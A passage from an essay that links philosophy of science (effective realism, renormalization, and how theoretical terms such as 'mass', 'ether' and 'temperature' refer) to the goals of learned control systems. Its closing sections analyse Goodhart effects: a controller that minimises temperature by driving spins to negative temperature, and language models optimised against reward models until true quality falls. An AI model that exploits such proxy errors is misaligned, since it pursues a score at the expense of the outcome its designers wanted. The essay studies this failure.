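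Fraser concedes that renormalization results don't defeat this scepticism on their own. He separates the task of stating what a realist should believe from the task of defending realism, and says that he has attempted only the first. He does offer two partial replies:

- Physicists have become better at exploring the alternatives to their theories. Earlier generations had no tool that showed how a change at one scale affects behaviour at another, so their failures may be a poor guide to ours.
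- Steven Weinberg argued that any theory that satisfies a few general principles must look like a quantum field theory at low energies. One of these principles is, roughly, that distant experiments don't affect each other. But a thorough sceptic will doubt the principles too, as Fraser admits.

If a theory's predictions hardly change when possible corrections are added, that is good evidence that its numbers and relations will last, but much weaker evidence about what stands in those relations. Suppose an astronomer in 1850 had added every correction to Newton's law in powers of r₀/r and found that, with r₀ small, the orbits of the planets hardly changed. She could have correctly predicted that the next theory would give nearly the same orbits, even though general relativity contains no gravitational force and so belongs to a kind of theory she hadn't considered. But she would have been wrong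 to predict that the next theory would keep the force.

Doreen Fraser uses the central result to argue against realism. If theories that differ greatly at high energies agree at low ones, we can't use the evidence to determine which of them is true. Effective realists can accept this, because they believe only what the theories share.

In a 2023 paper, Adam Koberinski and Doreen Fraser distinguish two kinds of renormalization methods. Some discard detail at every step and so can't be reversed, while others re-express a theory at a new scale without losing anything. Koberinski and Fraser argue that the reversible kind suits particle physics better, even for explaining why the Standard Model works at low energies. If they are right, effective realists can't base their case on the idea, taken from the study of materials, that detail disappears at larger scales. Physicists know independently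 that materials are made of atoms, but they have no such knowledge of what lies beyond the cut-off in particle physics.

### Does anything separate it from empiricism?

In a second objection, Ruetsche grants that the low-energy claims will last but questions whether they concern anything unobservable. A standard formula links correlation functions to the collision rates that experimenters measure. If correlation functions merely summarise what detectors register, believing in them is only believing that the theory's predictions are correct.

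An effective realist who says only that a theory will go on working in its domain holds a position close to van Fraassen's constructive empiricism. A constructive empiricist believes what a successful theory implies about observable things and remains agnostic about the rest. Van Fraassen allows scientists to talk and reason as if electrons existed, because doing so is useful. He would not reject anything this effective realist has said so far.

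Fraser thinks a key challenge for realists is to say what in the world correlation functions represent, or to find a better target for belief. Ladyman and Lorenzetti propose that realists should believe in modal structure. Empiricists don't believe in objective facts about what would have happened in experiments nobody performed, so anyone who does is a realist of some kind.

This does separate the two positions, but not on the basis of the physics. The renormalization group gives the same results whether or not the patterns it reveals have any modal force. Those results are a good guide for someone already inclined to believe in laws and possibilities who wants to know which ones to accept, but they give empiricists no new reason to change their minds.

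### Descriptions that never stop

An infinite idealization treats some quantity as if it had no limit. A continuous field, for instance, has a value at every point, however close together the points are. Rivat argues that effective theories imply such idealizations are not even close to accurate, and he raises this as an objection to Williams's and James Fraser's versions of selective realism.

Air illustrates the difficulty. Engineers describe it as a continuous fluid with a density at every point. A cube of air one micrometre wide holds about 25 million molecules, and random variation changes that number by only about 0.02%, so the cube's density is well defined. A cube one nanometre wide contains a molecule about one time in forty and is otherwise empty. The continuous description assigns a smooth density to both cubes and to infinitely many smaller ones. It is excellent for the first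 cube but useless for all the others. Yet an aircraft designer who uses the continuous equations makes hardly any error, because the design depends only on the density of much larger volumes.

Treating air as a continuous fluid gives a prediction with only a tiny error, but a realist can't infer from this that the fluid is a nearly correct picture of air. Similarly, James Fraser is right that removing the short-distance cut-off from a quantum field theory hardly affects a calculation at low energies, but this doesn't show that a field with values at arbitrarily close points is a nearly correct picture.

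In his doctoral thesis, Rivat suggests that we index truth to physical scales. We would then believe that air has a certain density over volumes at least a micrometre wide, and claim nothing about its density at points. Elay Shech's *The truths in physics are dependent on falsehoods*, an essay for a wider audience, defends realism about science in general in a similar way, by making scientific claims relative to a scale and to a theory's internal standards. This remedy seems right to me for air, where we know how to restate the claim, but a realist still has to restate the claims about each idealized entity. That is harder for a quantum field, whose description below the cut-off has no known replacement.

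### The trouble with light

Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles, has passed some of the most precise tests in science, so an effective realist should be able to say what to believe about it. Dougherty shows in *Effective and selective realisms* that the usual effective realist account fails for this theory.

In any quantum theory, the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 100%, a requirement called unitarity. Effective theories may violate unitarity at high energies without causing concern. For example, in the effective theory of light scattering off light at energies below the mass of the electron, the likelihood of scattering grows as the sixth power of the energy, so doubling the energy makes scattering 64 times as likely. This growth eventually violates unitarity, but only at energies beyond the theory's domain.

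A plain cut-off in quantum electrodynamics causes a worse failure. It adds a term proportional to Λ² to the photon's interaction with itself, whatever the photon's energy. Probabilities then fail to add up to one at every energy, including those where the theory is supposed to work, and raising the cut-off makes the failure larger. Physicists avoid this by using other methods, such as dimensional regularization, which treats the number of spacetime dimensions as a variable and sets it to four at the end. The choice of method therefore matters here, although Williams had counted insensitivity to the method as a sign that a result is robust.

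Dougherty assumes that any effective realist would reject the plain cut-off. He asks on what grounds, and he finds two possible answers.

The conservative answer keeps the traditional view that a theory's mathematics has a fixed literal meaning, and that realists merely choose which parts to believe. Physicists describe light with a quantity A, called the potential. Adding the gradient of any function α to A changes nothing measurable, so A and the altered potential seem to represent the same physical state. But a suitable α can introduce variations of arbitrarily high energy. If both potentials represent one state, it makes no sense to ask whether that state lies below the cut-off, and a conservative can reject the plain cut-off as incoherent. But to say what the theory does describe, a conservative needs a formulation that gives each state a single description. Dougherty thinks no one has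 developed this formulation yet, so conservatives are left waiting for new mathematics, like the older realists whom Williams criticised.

Radicals answer by working out what the mathematics means from how physicists use it. Physicists add a second field that keeps track of the changes to A that make no difference, and they require the equations to respect those changes at each energy scale separately. A cut-off then works, and the probabilities add up to one throughout the theory's domain. Radicals can therefore give a positive account of quantum electrodynamics.

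Dougherty favours the radical version but calls it underdeveloped. Its supporters have to interpret the mathematics case by case, and it isn't obvious that practice will always single out one interpretation. If two interpretations fit the practice equally well, supporters would need another reason to prefer one, and nobody has yet said what kind of reason that could be.

### What an instrumentalist would say

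Instrumentalists and effective realists accept the same equations, cut-offs and estimates of error, so instrumentalists can use every calculation in this debate. Jeremy Butterfield and Nazim Bouatta, whom Williams quotes as opponents, wrote that effective theories suggest "a rather opportunistic or instrumentalist attitude". Rivat and Grinbaum say the only certainty about fundamental questions is a provisional and instrumental one, that physicists currently can't do fruitful research without effective theories.

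Viscosity, a measure of how strongly a fluid resists flowing, illustrates their disagreement. We can use it to predict how fast air moves through a pipe, but not through a channel much narrower than the distance a molecule travels between collisions, which is about 70 nanometres in ordinary air.

For an instrumentalist, viscosity is a number that helps engineers predict some measurements from others. It is no longer useful in a narrow channel, and the instrumentalist sees no further question to answer. A constructive empiricist agrees that viscosity is useful but takes no view on whether air has such a property. An effective realist believes that air in an ordinary pipe really has a viscosity, because a falling ball, a slowing pendulum and the flow through a tube all give the same value. The realist doesn't hold this belief about air in the narrow channel, where the methods no longer agree.

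Inside the domain, the realist can explain why the three methods agree, and so has a reason to expect a fourth to give the same value. An instrumentalist may expect this too, but only because the first three agreed. Outside the domain, neither can offer a value. Effective realism specifies where to stop trusting a concept but has no rule for extending it further.

A learned concept usually has no cut-off in its equations and no renormalization group to test it. That leaves Wimsatt's test, which a system with only one source of data can't apply. If the gas controller has learned "temperature" from a single sensor, its records fit a property of the gas and a property of the sensor equally well. A second, independent thermometer would give an effective realist some reason to believe that the concept concerns the gas. But the realist still wouldn't know which property of the gas the word refers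 to, and so wouldn't know whether that property exists outside the recorded conditions. Rivat addresses that question in later work on reference.

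## What does a concept refer to when its theory holds only within a domain?

A goal is about whatever its concepts refer to. If "temperature" in the gas controller's goal refers to a property of the matter in the vessel, the controller succeeds when the matter is at 300 kelvin, even if the radiation is far hotter. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of how a word comes to refer to one thing rather than another. They developed these accounts for human speakers and scientific terms, so applying them to a machine's learned concepts takes a further step. The accounts mostly give the same answers inside a theory's domain but different answers outside it.

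### Descriptions and causes

On a view that goes back to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, a word refers to whatever fits the description speakers associate with it. Rivat points out that this is awkward for a science that keeps revising its theories, because a detailed description will probably contain mistakes, and then nothing fits it. Leaving out detail avoids the mistakes, but then many different things may fit the description.

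In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that a word can instead get its referent from contact with a thing, and that other speakers then use the word for the same thing. Putnam's *Meaning and Reference* (1973) imagines a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition, XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, and people on both described "water" in the same way. Putnam holds that the word still referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people had been drinking and pointing at.

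If he is right, speakers can be badly wrong about a thing and still refer to it. A chemist who believed that water was an element was still talking about H₂O. The word also had a definite referent in cases nobody at the time could have judged, such as a traveller's flask of XYZ.

But the causal theory seems to make reference too easy. Every observation has some cause, so a chemist who introduces a word for "whatever causes these effects" can hardly fail to refer to something. Yet chemists found that "phlogiston" refers to nothing. Nola (1980) concludes that a scientist's theoretical beliefs must help fix the referent. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, also doubted the causal theory, because he thought a change of theory can attach a whole group of terms to new referents at once. His example was Newtonian mechanics. If so, tracing a word back to its first use won't reveal what it refers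 to now.

Contact with a cause also doesn't settle which cause the word refers to. Galileo used "heaviness" for whatever makes bodies near the ground fall. Pointing at a falling stone doesn't determine whether the word refers to a quality of the bodies, a force between them and the Earth, the curvature of spacetime, or many gravitons (hypothetical particles of gravity).

### Reference inside a domain

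Rivat's 2025 account of reference builds on one by the philosopher Stathis Psillos, who combined causes with descriptions. Rivat adds a restriction he calls the semantic constraint: a term refers to an entity only if one can specify that entity within the range of parameters over which the theory is empirically accurate. Suppose a theory describes a lattice of small blocks, and its predictions are inaccurate for blocks a millionth of a metre or smaller. Then the theory's terms don't refer to blocks that small, even if such blocks exist.

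With the constraint built in, a term refers to a thing under three conditions:

1. Causal link: speakers use the term to pick out the thing as a cause of some observed phenomena, within the domain where the theory is accurate.
2. Satisfaction: the thing fits the theory's core description of what causes those phenomena.
3. Tracking: that description concerns only conditions within the same range.

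Psillos's third condition requires the description to capture the properties essential to the explanation. Rivat thinks scientists often can't tell which properties those are, since a later theory may show that they could have made the same predictions with fewer assumptions. They can more easily tell where a theory has been accurate.

Rivat's main example is the atomic nucleus. In 1909 Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden, who worked in Ernest Rutherford's laboratory, fired positively charged alpha particles at thin metal foils and found that some bounced back. Electrons were too light to do this, so Rutherford inferred in 1911 that each atom has a small, heavy, charged centre. The particles' energy limited how close they could get to it. An alpha particle of 7.7 million electronvolts that heads straight for a gold nucleus turns back about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ metres from its centre, roughly four times the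 radius physicists now give the nucleus, so the experiment couldn't detect any parts inside. On Rivat's account, Rutherford's "atomic nucleus" referred to a compact lump of charge and not to individual neutrons or quarks. Describing the nucleus as a point doesn't help fix the referent either, because that description concerns distances the experiment couldn't reach. Protons are a borderline case, since Rutherford didn't obtain hydrogen nuclei by bombarding nitrogen until 1917.

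This verdict assumes, as Rivat openly does, that the world contains nuclei in addition to the particles that make them up. Someone who thinks a nucleus is just its protons and neutrons would agree with the causal theorists that Rutherford referred to those particles without knowing it.

Galileo's "heaviness" also refers. His law covers bodies close to the ground but not the Earth itself, so the word can't refer to a force between the Earth and a body. It refers to a large-scale property of bodies near the ground. Newton makes gravity a relation between two bodies, but Rivat argues that this doesn't contradict Galileo, because the two descriptions concern different, overlapping domains. At height z above an Earth of mass M and radius R, Newton's force per unit mass is GM/(R + z)², which for small z is practically the constant GM/R². Someone who stays near the ground can therefore treat that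 number as a property of the bodies there. Rivat admits that philosophers still have to explain how a relation can reduce to a property of one body.

Nineteenth-century physicists thought that a medium called the luminiferous ether carried light. In Maxwell's version, it consisted of fine particles that passed the waves along mechanically. These core properties concern distances far too short for anyone to test at the time, so the term "ether" fails to refer. Physicists could still refer to light waves, because they had good evidence from diffraction and interference that light behaves as a wave over longer distances, and the rival ether theories agreed about that. Psillos, however, thinks "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field, which also carries light and stores its energy. Rivat answers that if we drop the mechanical properties to make the field fit, the remaining description also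 fits quite different things, such as a background spacetime that contains photons.

Phlogiston fails in a similar way. Chemists had clear evidence that burning involves an exchange of something, but not that the burning substance gives it off rather than takes it in. Since most metals gain weight when they turn to powder in the heat, defenders of phlogiston commonly assumed that it was lighter than air, and they had no independent way to check. A vaguer term such as "principle of combustion" could have referred successfully if chemists had used it for the agent of the exchange without taking a view on the direction. The range of conditions here depends on several factors, including the kinds of substances chemists had tried and their weights and volumes. Supporters of the oxygen theory widened the range, for instance by studying sulphur and phosphorus in closed vessels with limited air,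 and so gathered evidence that the extra weight came from outside the metal.

Both verdicts depend on which properties belong to the core description. Rivat takes that description as given, following the standard interpretation of each theory, so his account can't settle a dispute with someone like Psillos, who puts different properties in the core. The problem would be worse for the gas controller, because nobody has written down a description of its concept of temperature.

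### Will the referent survive the next theory?

A term that meets the three conditions could still refer to nothing, but Rivat thinks the risk is small for effective theories. On his reading of history, terms typically failed to refer because part of their description concerned circumstances nobody had tested, and his third condition stops such parts from fixing the referent. The rest of the description hardly depends on the next theory, because the corrections from any new physics shrink far from the cut-off, as they did in the expansions for gravity. For a theory without a cut-off, he suggests a looser test, in which scientists check whether the description still holds under several plausible accounts of what lies beyond the tested range. For example, Rutherford's description held whether the nucleus was a point or a ball of charge.

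Rivat acknowledges that a future theory might describe even the old domain in terms that clash with the present description. He also leaves aside terms whose values change with scale, such as the strength of the electromagnetic interaction. He expects complications in less mathematical sciences, where a domain may depend on many properties, some of which have no numerical value.

Rivat recommends presuming that a theory's terms refer to nothing real in unexplored domains until there is evidence that they do. This is sensible advice about belief, since a scientist loses little by not believing in an entity that no experiment can reach. The same presumption is more harmful when applied to goals. A medical system that presumes "healthy" refers to nothing in patients unlike those in its data has no reason, based on that goal, to prefer one outcome to another for them.

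### Two candidates for "mass"

Rivat's cases mostly concern whether a term refers to anything. Newton's "mass" raises a different problem, because two quantities in relativity resemble it. A body's rest mass, or proper mass, is the same for every observer. Its relativistic mass is the rest mass multiplied by γ, the factor that corrects Newton's formula for momentum, so it increases with the body's speed.

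Newton held that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true of relativistic mass but not rest mass. He also held that a body's mass doesn't depend on how it moves, which is true of rest mass but not relativistic mass. Field (1973) concluded in *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* that Newton's word "mass" partially denoted each quantity and fully denoted neither.

Under Field's rule, a sentence that contains such a word is true only if it is true on both readings, and false only if it is false on both. "The Earth has more mass than the Moon" is true. Taken as exact claims, "momentum is mass times velocity" and "mass doesn't depend on motion" are each neither true nor false. But the sentence that joins them with "and" is false, because each reading makes one half of it false. Newton's mechanics can therefore be false as a whole even though neither of these parts is false.

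John Earman and Arthur Fine replied in 1977 that there is strong evidence that Newton's word referred to rest mass. Rivadulla (2004), in *The Newtonian Limit of Relativity Theory and the Rationality of Theory Change*, takes their side and argues from the mathematics of relativity. A body's energy E and momentum p differ from one observer to another, but the combination

m = √(E²/c² − p²)/c

has the same value for all of them, and it is the rest mass. For Rivadulla this is the only mass in physics, and talk of a second, velocity-dependent mass is redundant and misleading. Einstein gave similar advice in a letter of 1948. Max Jammer, a historian of physics, still saw no cogent reason in 2000 to identify rest mass with Newton's mass.

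Relativity has a version of Newton's momentum formula in which the mass is rest mass. It uses a four-dimensional velocity, which divides the distance a body covers by the time on the body's own clock. The formula is then correct, but "velocity" no longer means what Newton meant by it, so the doubt about reference now applies to "velocity" instead of "mass". Rivadulla makes a good case that physicists now need only one concept of mass. But Field's claim was about what "mass" referred to when Newton used it, two centuries before anyone had reason to separate the two quantities, and current usage can't by itself establish that.

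It may help to ask how close together a term's possible referents lie, as Norton (2017) does in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*. If a bag of coins weighs 51 grams and each coin weighs about 5, we infer that it holds ten coins, because it can't hold 10.2. Similarly, a term can keep its referent through large errors in its theory if no other candidate lies nearby. Norton argues that the famous examples of unstable reference, including "mass", fail if the candidates are sparse. But sparseness doesn't help when two candidates fit equally well, as when a bag weighs 52.5 grams, halfway between ten coins and eleven. "Mass" seems closer to that case, because rest mass and relativistic mass fitted the data equally well at the speeds Newton could study.

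### Cases without a rule

Field's puzzle has a short list of possible answers, but there may be no such list for the gap that Friedrich Waismann described in 1945 and called open texture. Suppose the animal next door looks and behaves like a cat, but then grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Waismann thought that our use of the word "cat" doesn't settle whether this animal is one, because nobody laid down a rule for such a case.

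Open texture differs from ordinary vagueness. "Bald" is vague, and people often meet men who are borderline cases. "Cat" causes no trouble in practice, and we would doubt how to use it only if the strange animal turned up. We can add rules for the odd cases we think of, but Waismann argued that we can't think of them all.

Papineau (1996) finds a related gap in theoretical terms. Some philosophers had argued that if the mind works like a connectionist network (a web of simple connected units), nobody has beliefs, because such a mind contains no states with the internal causal structure that beliefs are supposed to have. This follows only if that structure is part of the definition of "belief", and Papineau thinks there is no determinate answer to whether it is.

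For a causal theorist, the giant animal either is or isn't the same kind of thing as ordinary cats, and a biologist could find out which. Waismann would expect us to still have to decide whether to call it a cat, even after hearing the biologist's report. The causal theory seems stronger for a word like "water", because samples of water share a hidden composition that explains how they behave. It is less persuasive for "healthy" or "tidy", because the things we describe with these words may share no such composition.

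### Parts of possible worlds

A goal needs outcomes to rank as well as concepts. Baron and colleagues think that a model of an effective theory, meaning a solution of its equations, approximates only part of a physically possible world, because effective laws break down outside their domains. This is a weaker claim than the natural view that each model is a complete possible world. A Newtonian model of planets around a star may accurately describe some stellar system, but it doesn't specify what the rest of that world is like.

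Taken literally, their principle covers every model of such a theory, including one in which a Newtonian rocket travels at twice the speed of light. They deal with problem cases by treating a model as a guide to possibility unless a well-supported physical principle counts against it. Relativity's speed limit is presumably such a principle.

Baron and colleagues concede that they can't work out which models correspond to complete worlds. This doesn't worry them, since scientists rarely draw conclusions about worlds as a whole. But in textbook decision theory, a utility function usually assigns a number to each complete outcome, a history of the world that leaves out nothing the agent cares about. Baron and colleagues don't discuss utility functions, but it seems to follow from their view that an effective theory supplies only fragments of these outcomes. Someone then has to add a rule that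 turns a ranking of fragments into a ranking of worlds.

Sometimes the rule is easy to find. If two actions differ only in what happens inside the vessel, the gas controller can compare the fragments and treat everything else as equal. But suppose it can hold the gas at exactly 300 kelvin only by venting heat into a laboratory where biologists grow cell cultures. The theory of gases has no model of cells, so the controller can't use it to weigh the effect on the cultures against the effect on the gas.

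In Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, an agent assigns values to propositions, such as "the gas is at 300 kelvin", rather than to complete worlds. The value of a proposition is an average of the values of the different ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. So the agent still needs values for more detailed outcomes, and some of the details may lie outside the theory's domain.

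### "Keep total mass constant"

Suppose a control system has learned "mass" from data on slow-moving objects, and its designers gave it the goal of keeping total mass constant. It now controls two bodies, each with a rest mass of 1 kg, and can use outside energy to speed them up. In relativity, "total mass" could mean the sum of the rest masses, the sum of the relativistic masses, or the rest mass of the pair as a single system, which we get by putting the pair's total energy and momentum into the formula for m. At 0.6 times the speed of light, γ is 1.25.

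| Event | Sum of rest masses | Sum of relativistic masses | Rest mass of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bodies go from rest to 0.6c in opposite directions | stays at 2 kg | 2 kg → 2.5 kg | 2 kg → 2.5 kg |
| The bodies go from rest to 0.6c in the same direction | stays at 2 kg | 2 kg → 2.5 kg | stays at 2 kg |
| The bodies, already moving towards each other at 0.6c, collide and stick | 2 kg → 2.5 kg | stays at 2.5 kg | stays at 2.5 kg |

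The last row assumes that no energy escapes, which is unrealistic for a collision with the energy of about 11 megatons of TNT. At 300 metres per second, the three quantities would agree to within about a nanogram in every row, so the system's data can't show which of them its goal is about.

Rivat doesn't discuss "mass", but he takes Newton's "gravity" to refer to a relation between slowly moving bodies. If we treat "mass" the same way, it refers to a property of slowly moving bodies, and the goal then ranks none of the outcomes in the table. But his conditions also allow a different reading, because the semantic constraint doesn't exclude rest mass or relativistic mass. Both can be found at low speeds, where both fit Newton's description within measurement error.

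On Field's account, "total mass stayed constant" is neither true nor false after any of the three events, because his two quantities disagree in every row. The sentence is true if the system leaves both bodies at rest. An agent might adopt a policy of doing only what both readings permit, but Field's rule doesn't require this because it is only about truth.

Earman and Fine's reply settles the mass of each body but not the total mass, because the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts in Newton's mechanics but not in relativity. If "total mass" means the sum of the rest masses, the system can speed the bodies up by any amount but must prevent the collision. If it means the rest mass of the pair, the system can allow the collision but can speed the bodies up only if they move together.

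For a causal theorist, what a concept refers to depends on what produced the data it was learned from. A scale under a sealed box responds to all the energy inside, including the motion of the contents, so a system that learned "mass" by weighing sealed boxes may be referring to the rest mass of the whole. A system that learned it by counting atoms of known kinds may be referring to the sum of the atoms' rest masses. Two systems with identical numbers in their records could then have different goals, just as people on Earth and Twin Earth meant different liquids by "water".

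Newton's mechanics also has a model of the collision, in which the two bodies form a lump of exactly 2 kg and no energy escapes. On Baron and colleagues' view, this model doesn't show what is possible at such speeds, and relativity rules out the outcome. A system that planned with Newton's equations would expect the collision to leave total mass unchanged, and would approve it based on an outcome that can't occur.

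If "mass" has an open texture, the designers' use of the word doesn't determine what "total mass" means at such speeds, because they never considered them. The system can't discover a meaning from that use, so someone has to decide on one. The designers can do this in advance only if they think of the case. Otherwise, the system may have to act before anyone has decided.

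## What goes wrong when a goal is pursued past the domain of its concepts?

The system that had to keep total mass constant could avoid the problem by leaving both bodies at rest. Many goals don't allow this, because the outcomes that score highest lie outside the domain of the goal's concepts. A system that pursues such a goal well will leave the domain even if nothing else in its surroundings changes.

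### Two ways to ask for cold

Consider N atomic nuclei in a magnetic field. Each has a spin with two possible states, and the upper state has more energy than the lower one by an amount e. Suppose n of the spins are in the upper, excited state. Physicists define temperature through entropy, which is k times the logarithm of the number of arrangements with a given energy. Here that is the number of ways to choose which n spins are excited. Exciting one more spin multiplies this number by about (N − n)/n, so the energy e adds k ln((N − n)/n) to the entropy. Since 1/T is the entropy gained per unit of energy,

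T = e/(k ln((N − n)/n)).

With a quarter of the spins excited, T is 0.91 e/k. With exactly half excited, the logarithm is zero and T is infinite. With 51% excited, the logarithm is slightly below zero and T is about −25 e/k.

These negative temperatures are hotter than any positive temperature, not colder than absolute zero. When more than half the spins are excited, they gain entropy by losing energy, whereas an ordinary body gains entropy by receiving energy. Heat therefore flows from the spins to any ordinary body they touch, however hot that body is.

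| Share excited | T, in units of e/k | 1/T, in units of k/e |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.22 | 4.60 |
| 25% | 0.91 | 1.10 |
| 49% | 25 | 0.04 |
| 51% | −25 | −0.04 |
| 75% | −0.91 | −1.10 |
| 99% | −0.22 | −4.60 |

Designers who want the spins cold could tell a controller to minimise T or to maximise 1/T. As long as fewer than half the spins are excited, the two goals rank every pair of states in the same order. Over the full range, though, T is lowest when just over half the spins are excited. With 100 spins, a controller that minimises T excites 51. With a million, it excites 500,001, and T reaches −250,000 e/k. A controller that maximises 1/T puts every spin in its lower state, as the designers wanted.

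Each of these goals is an extension of the designers' original one, meaning that it ranks outcomes outside the domain and agrees with the original ranking inside it. The formula for T works on both sides of the halfway point, but the designers wrongly assumed that a lower T always means colder, which is true only while T is positive.

A weak controller would never reveal the mistake. If it starts with a quarter of the spins excited and lowers T in small steps, it removes energy at every step and cools the spins. To reach negative T by adding energy, it would first have to pass through states with higher and higher T. Only a controller that can compare distant states will find the better score at negative T. It could get there by quickly reversing the magnetic field, which swaps the two energy levels, so a system with 49% of its spins excited would then have 51% excited.

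### Which temperature?

Dunkel and Hilbert (2013), in *Inconsistent thermostatistics and negative absolute temperatures*, dispute that these temperatures are real and attribute them to the standard definition of entropy, which counts the arrangements at a given energy. They prefer a definition that J. W. Gibbs derived in 1902, which counts the arrangements at or below that energy. This count can only grow as energy is added, so the resulting temperature is never negative.

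One of their arguments concerns a single quantum particle in a box of length L. The particle's energy E falls as the box gets longer, so it pushes outwards on the walls with a force of 2E/L. Gibbs's entropy gives this result, but the standard entropy gives −2E/L, as if the particle pulled the walls inwards. The standard entropy also gives a negative temperature, even though the system is ordinary.

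On the other side, Baldovin, Iubini and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Mechanics of Systems with Negative Temperature*, conclude that negative temperatures are consistent with thermodynamics, in and out of equilibrium. The spins also support this view. Two blocks of spins that are each 75% excited exchange no heat on average, so by the zeroth law they should have the same temperature. The standard formula gives them the same temperature, but Gibbs's formula gives several million e/k for a block of 100 spins and around a hundred e/k for a block of 20. The standard definition therefore seems better for predicting which way heat flows, whatever its faults for a single particle.

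The dispute matters in practice for a controller told to minimise T. Gibbs's temperature is always positive, so minimising it and maximising its inverse are the same goal, and both lead to the ground state. Dunkel and Hilbert note that the two definitions hardly differ for most large systems whose number of states rises with energy, such as gases in jars. A controller trained on such systems could have learned either definition of "temperature", and no one could tell which from its records.

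### Why a search does worse than drift

A system can drift out of a concept's domain by accident, as when a seal breaks and gas leaks away. Descriptions that use the concept will then contain errors, but these have no particular tendency to make the outcome look good. A search for the highest score, however, selects outcomes that the errors make look better than they are.

A one-line model shows the size of the effect:

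score = true value + d × z,

where d is the distance from the conditions in the data and z is a random number drawn from the standard bell curve. The error is as likely to be negative as positive, and its typical size grows with d. Let there be 100,000 states close to the data, with d = 0.1, and 1,000 states far from it, with d = 3. Suppose true values also follow a bell curve with a spread of 1, around an average of 0 for the near states and −2 for the far ones.

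The state with the highest score almost always lies far from the data, though only about 1% of randomly picked states do. It scores just over 8, but its true value is about −1. The best-scoring state near the data has a true value of about 4.4, but the search passes over it because its score is also only 4.4. In this example, the search does worse than a random pick, which has a true value of about 0 on average.

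Without the far states, a longer search would still help. Every error would be of size 0.1, so the winner's score would slightly overstate its true value, but higher-scoring states would still be better on average. The harm comes from including states with large errors.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak Goodhart effect, where pushing the measure further is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. They prove that the difference depends on the tail of the error's distribution (how common very large errors are). Errors that grow with distance from the domain can produce a long tail if there is no limit on how far the system can go. A follow-up by Majka and El-Mhamdi, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. When large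 values of both are rare, dependence between them doesn't change the result.

Optimising a score can go wrong close to the data as well as far from it, because the score can also be wrong about familiar cases. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) analyses a small model with a handful of possible outputs, where every quantity can be calculated exactly. In one version, the score is too high for outputs that are rare at first. As the optimiser shifts probability towards higher scores, true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then falls to about 0.40. In another version, the largest error is on an output that is already common, and even a method that can adjust the outputs only within narrow limits ends with a true reward of 0.04 and a score of 0.87.

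### Extremal Goodhart

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen. In the regressional case, selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its random error. In the causal case, an intervention breaks the link between measure and goal, as when a controller warms its own sensor instead of the gas. The adversarial case involves another agent with different aims.

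The remaining case, extremal Goodhart, is the one that concerns domains. A measure is correlated with a goal in ordinary conditions, but selecting for extreme values of the measure moves the system into conditions where that relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant divide this case in two.

- **Model insufficiency.** The measure is a simplified version of the true relationship, and the simplification is good enough only near the data. Their example is a formula that leaves out higher-order terms because they are small in the observed range. This is the situation of someone who uses Galileo's law, or his law with one correction, at a height of thousands of kilometres.
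- **Change in regime.** The measure is related to the goal in one way up to some boundary and in another way beyond it. Their model is G = M + x when the measure M is at most a, and G = M + y when it is larger, where G is the goal. An instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit behaves in this way.

The controller that minimises T runs into the second problem. If its score is −T, the boundary is at a score of zero. Below zero, a higher score means colder spins, but any score above zero means spins hotter than all those with scores below zero.

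Errors of the first type grow gradually, so accurate measurements inside the domain may give some warning of them, as they did for gravity. Such measurements may give no warning of the second type, for the same reason that measurements of liquid water don't reveal that it will boil. *Embedded Agency* (2019) similarly points out that optimisers may behave very differently once they search harder, often with little or no warning. This makes the extremal case harder to anticipate than the regressional one.

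### Optimising against a learned measure of quality

The most careful measurements of this effect come from language models. Developers often want a model to give answers that people prefer, but they can't ask people to judge every answer. So they collect people's judgements of which answer is better in a limited number of pairs, and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict those judgements. The reward model learns a concept of a good answer from the kinds of answers in those pairs.

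In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when a developer pushes this predicted score as high as possible. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on this "gold" model's judgements of 100,000 pairs of answers.

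They raised the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. In reinforcement learning, training repeatedly adjusts the model itself. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

For best-of-n sampling, the gain in gold score followed the formula

gain = d(α − βd),

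where α and β depend on the reward model. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the spread of answers has moved from that of the original model. The gain is greatest at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain has gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully with n up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores held up for longer. For reinforcement learning, the formula that fitted best was d(α − β log d).

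Gao and colleagues think extremal Goodhart is the main cause of the fall. They imagine a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are always better. It learns to score longer answers higher, and training against it then produces answers so long that extra length no longer helps. They also note that independent error with a bell-curve distribution can't explain the fall, because the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score. They acknowledge that error with longer tails could explain it. The experiment doesn't distinguish this explanation from extremal Goodhart, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang's later theorem gives a reason to take it seriously.

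Either way, the concept of a good answer built into the proxy failed here. Training pushed the language model towards answers that the proxy scored highly, and the concept misjudged many of the answers that training then produced. The model had not acquired an unrelated aim. Contrary to the expectation that a more capable system makes things worse, a language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same.

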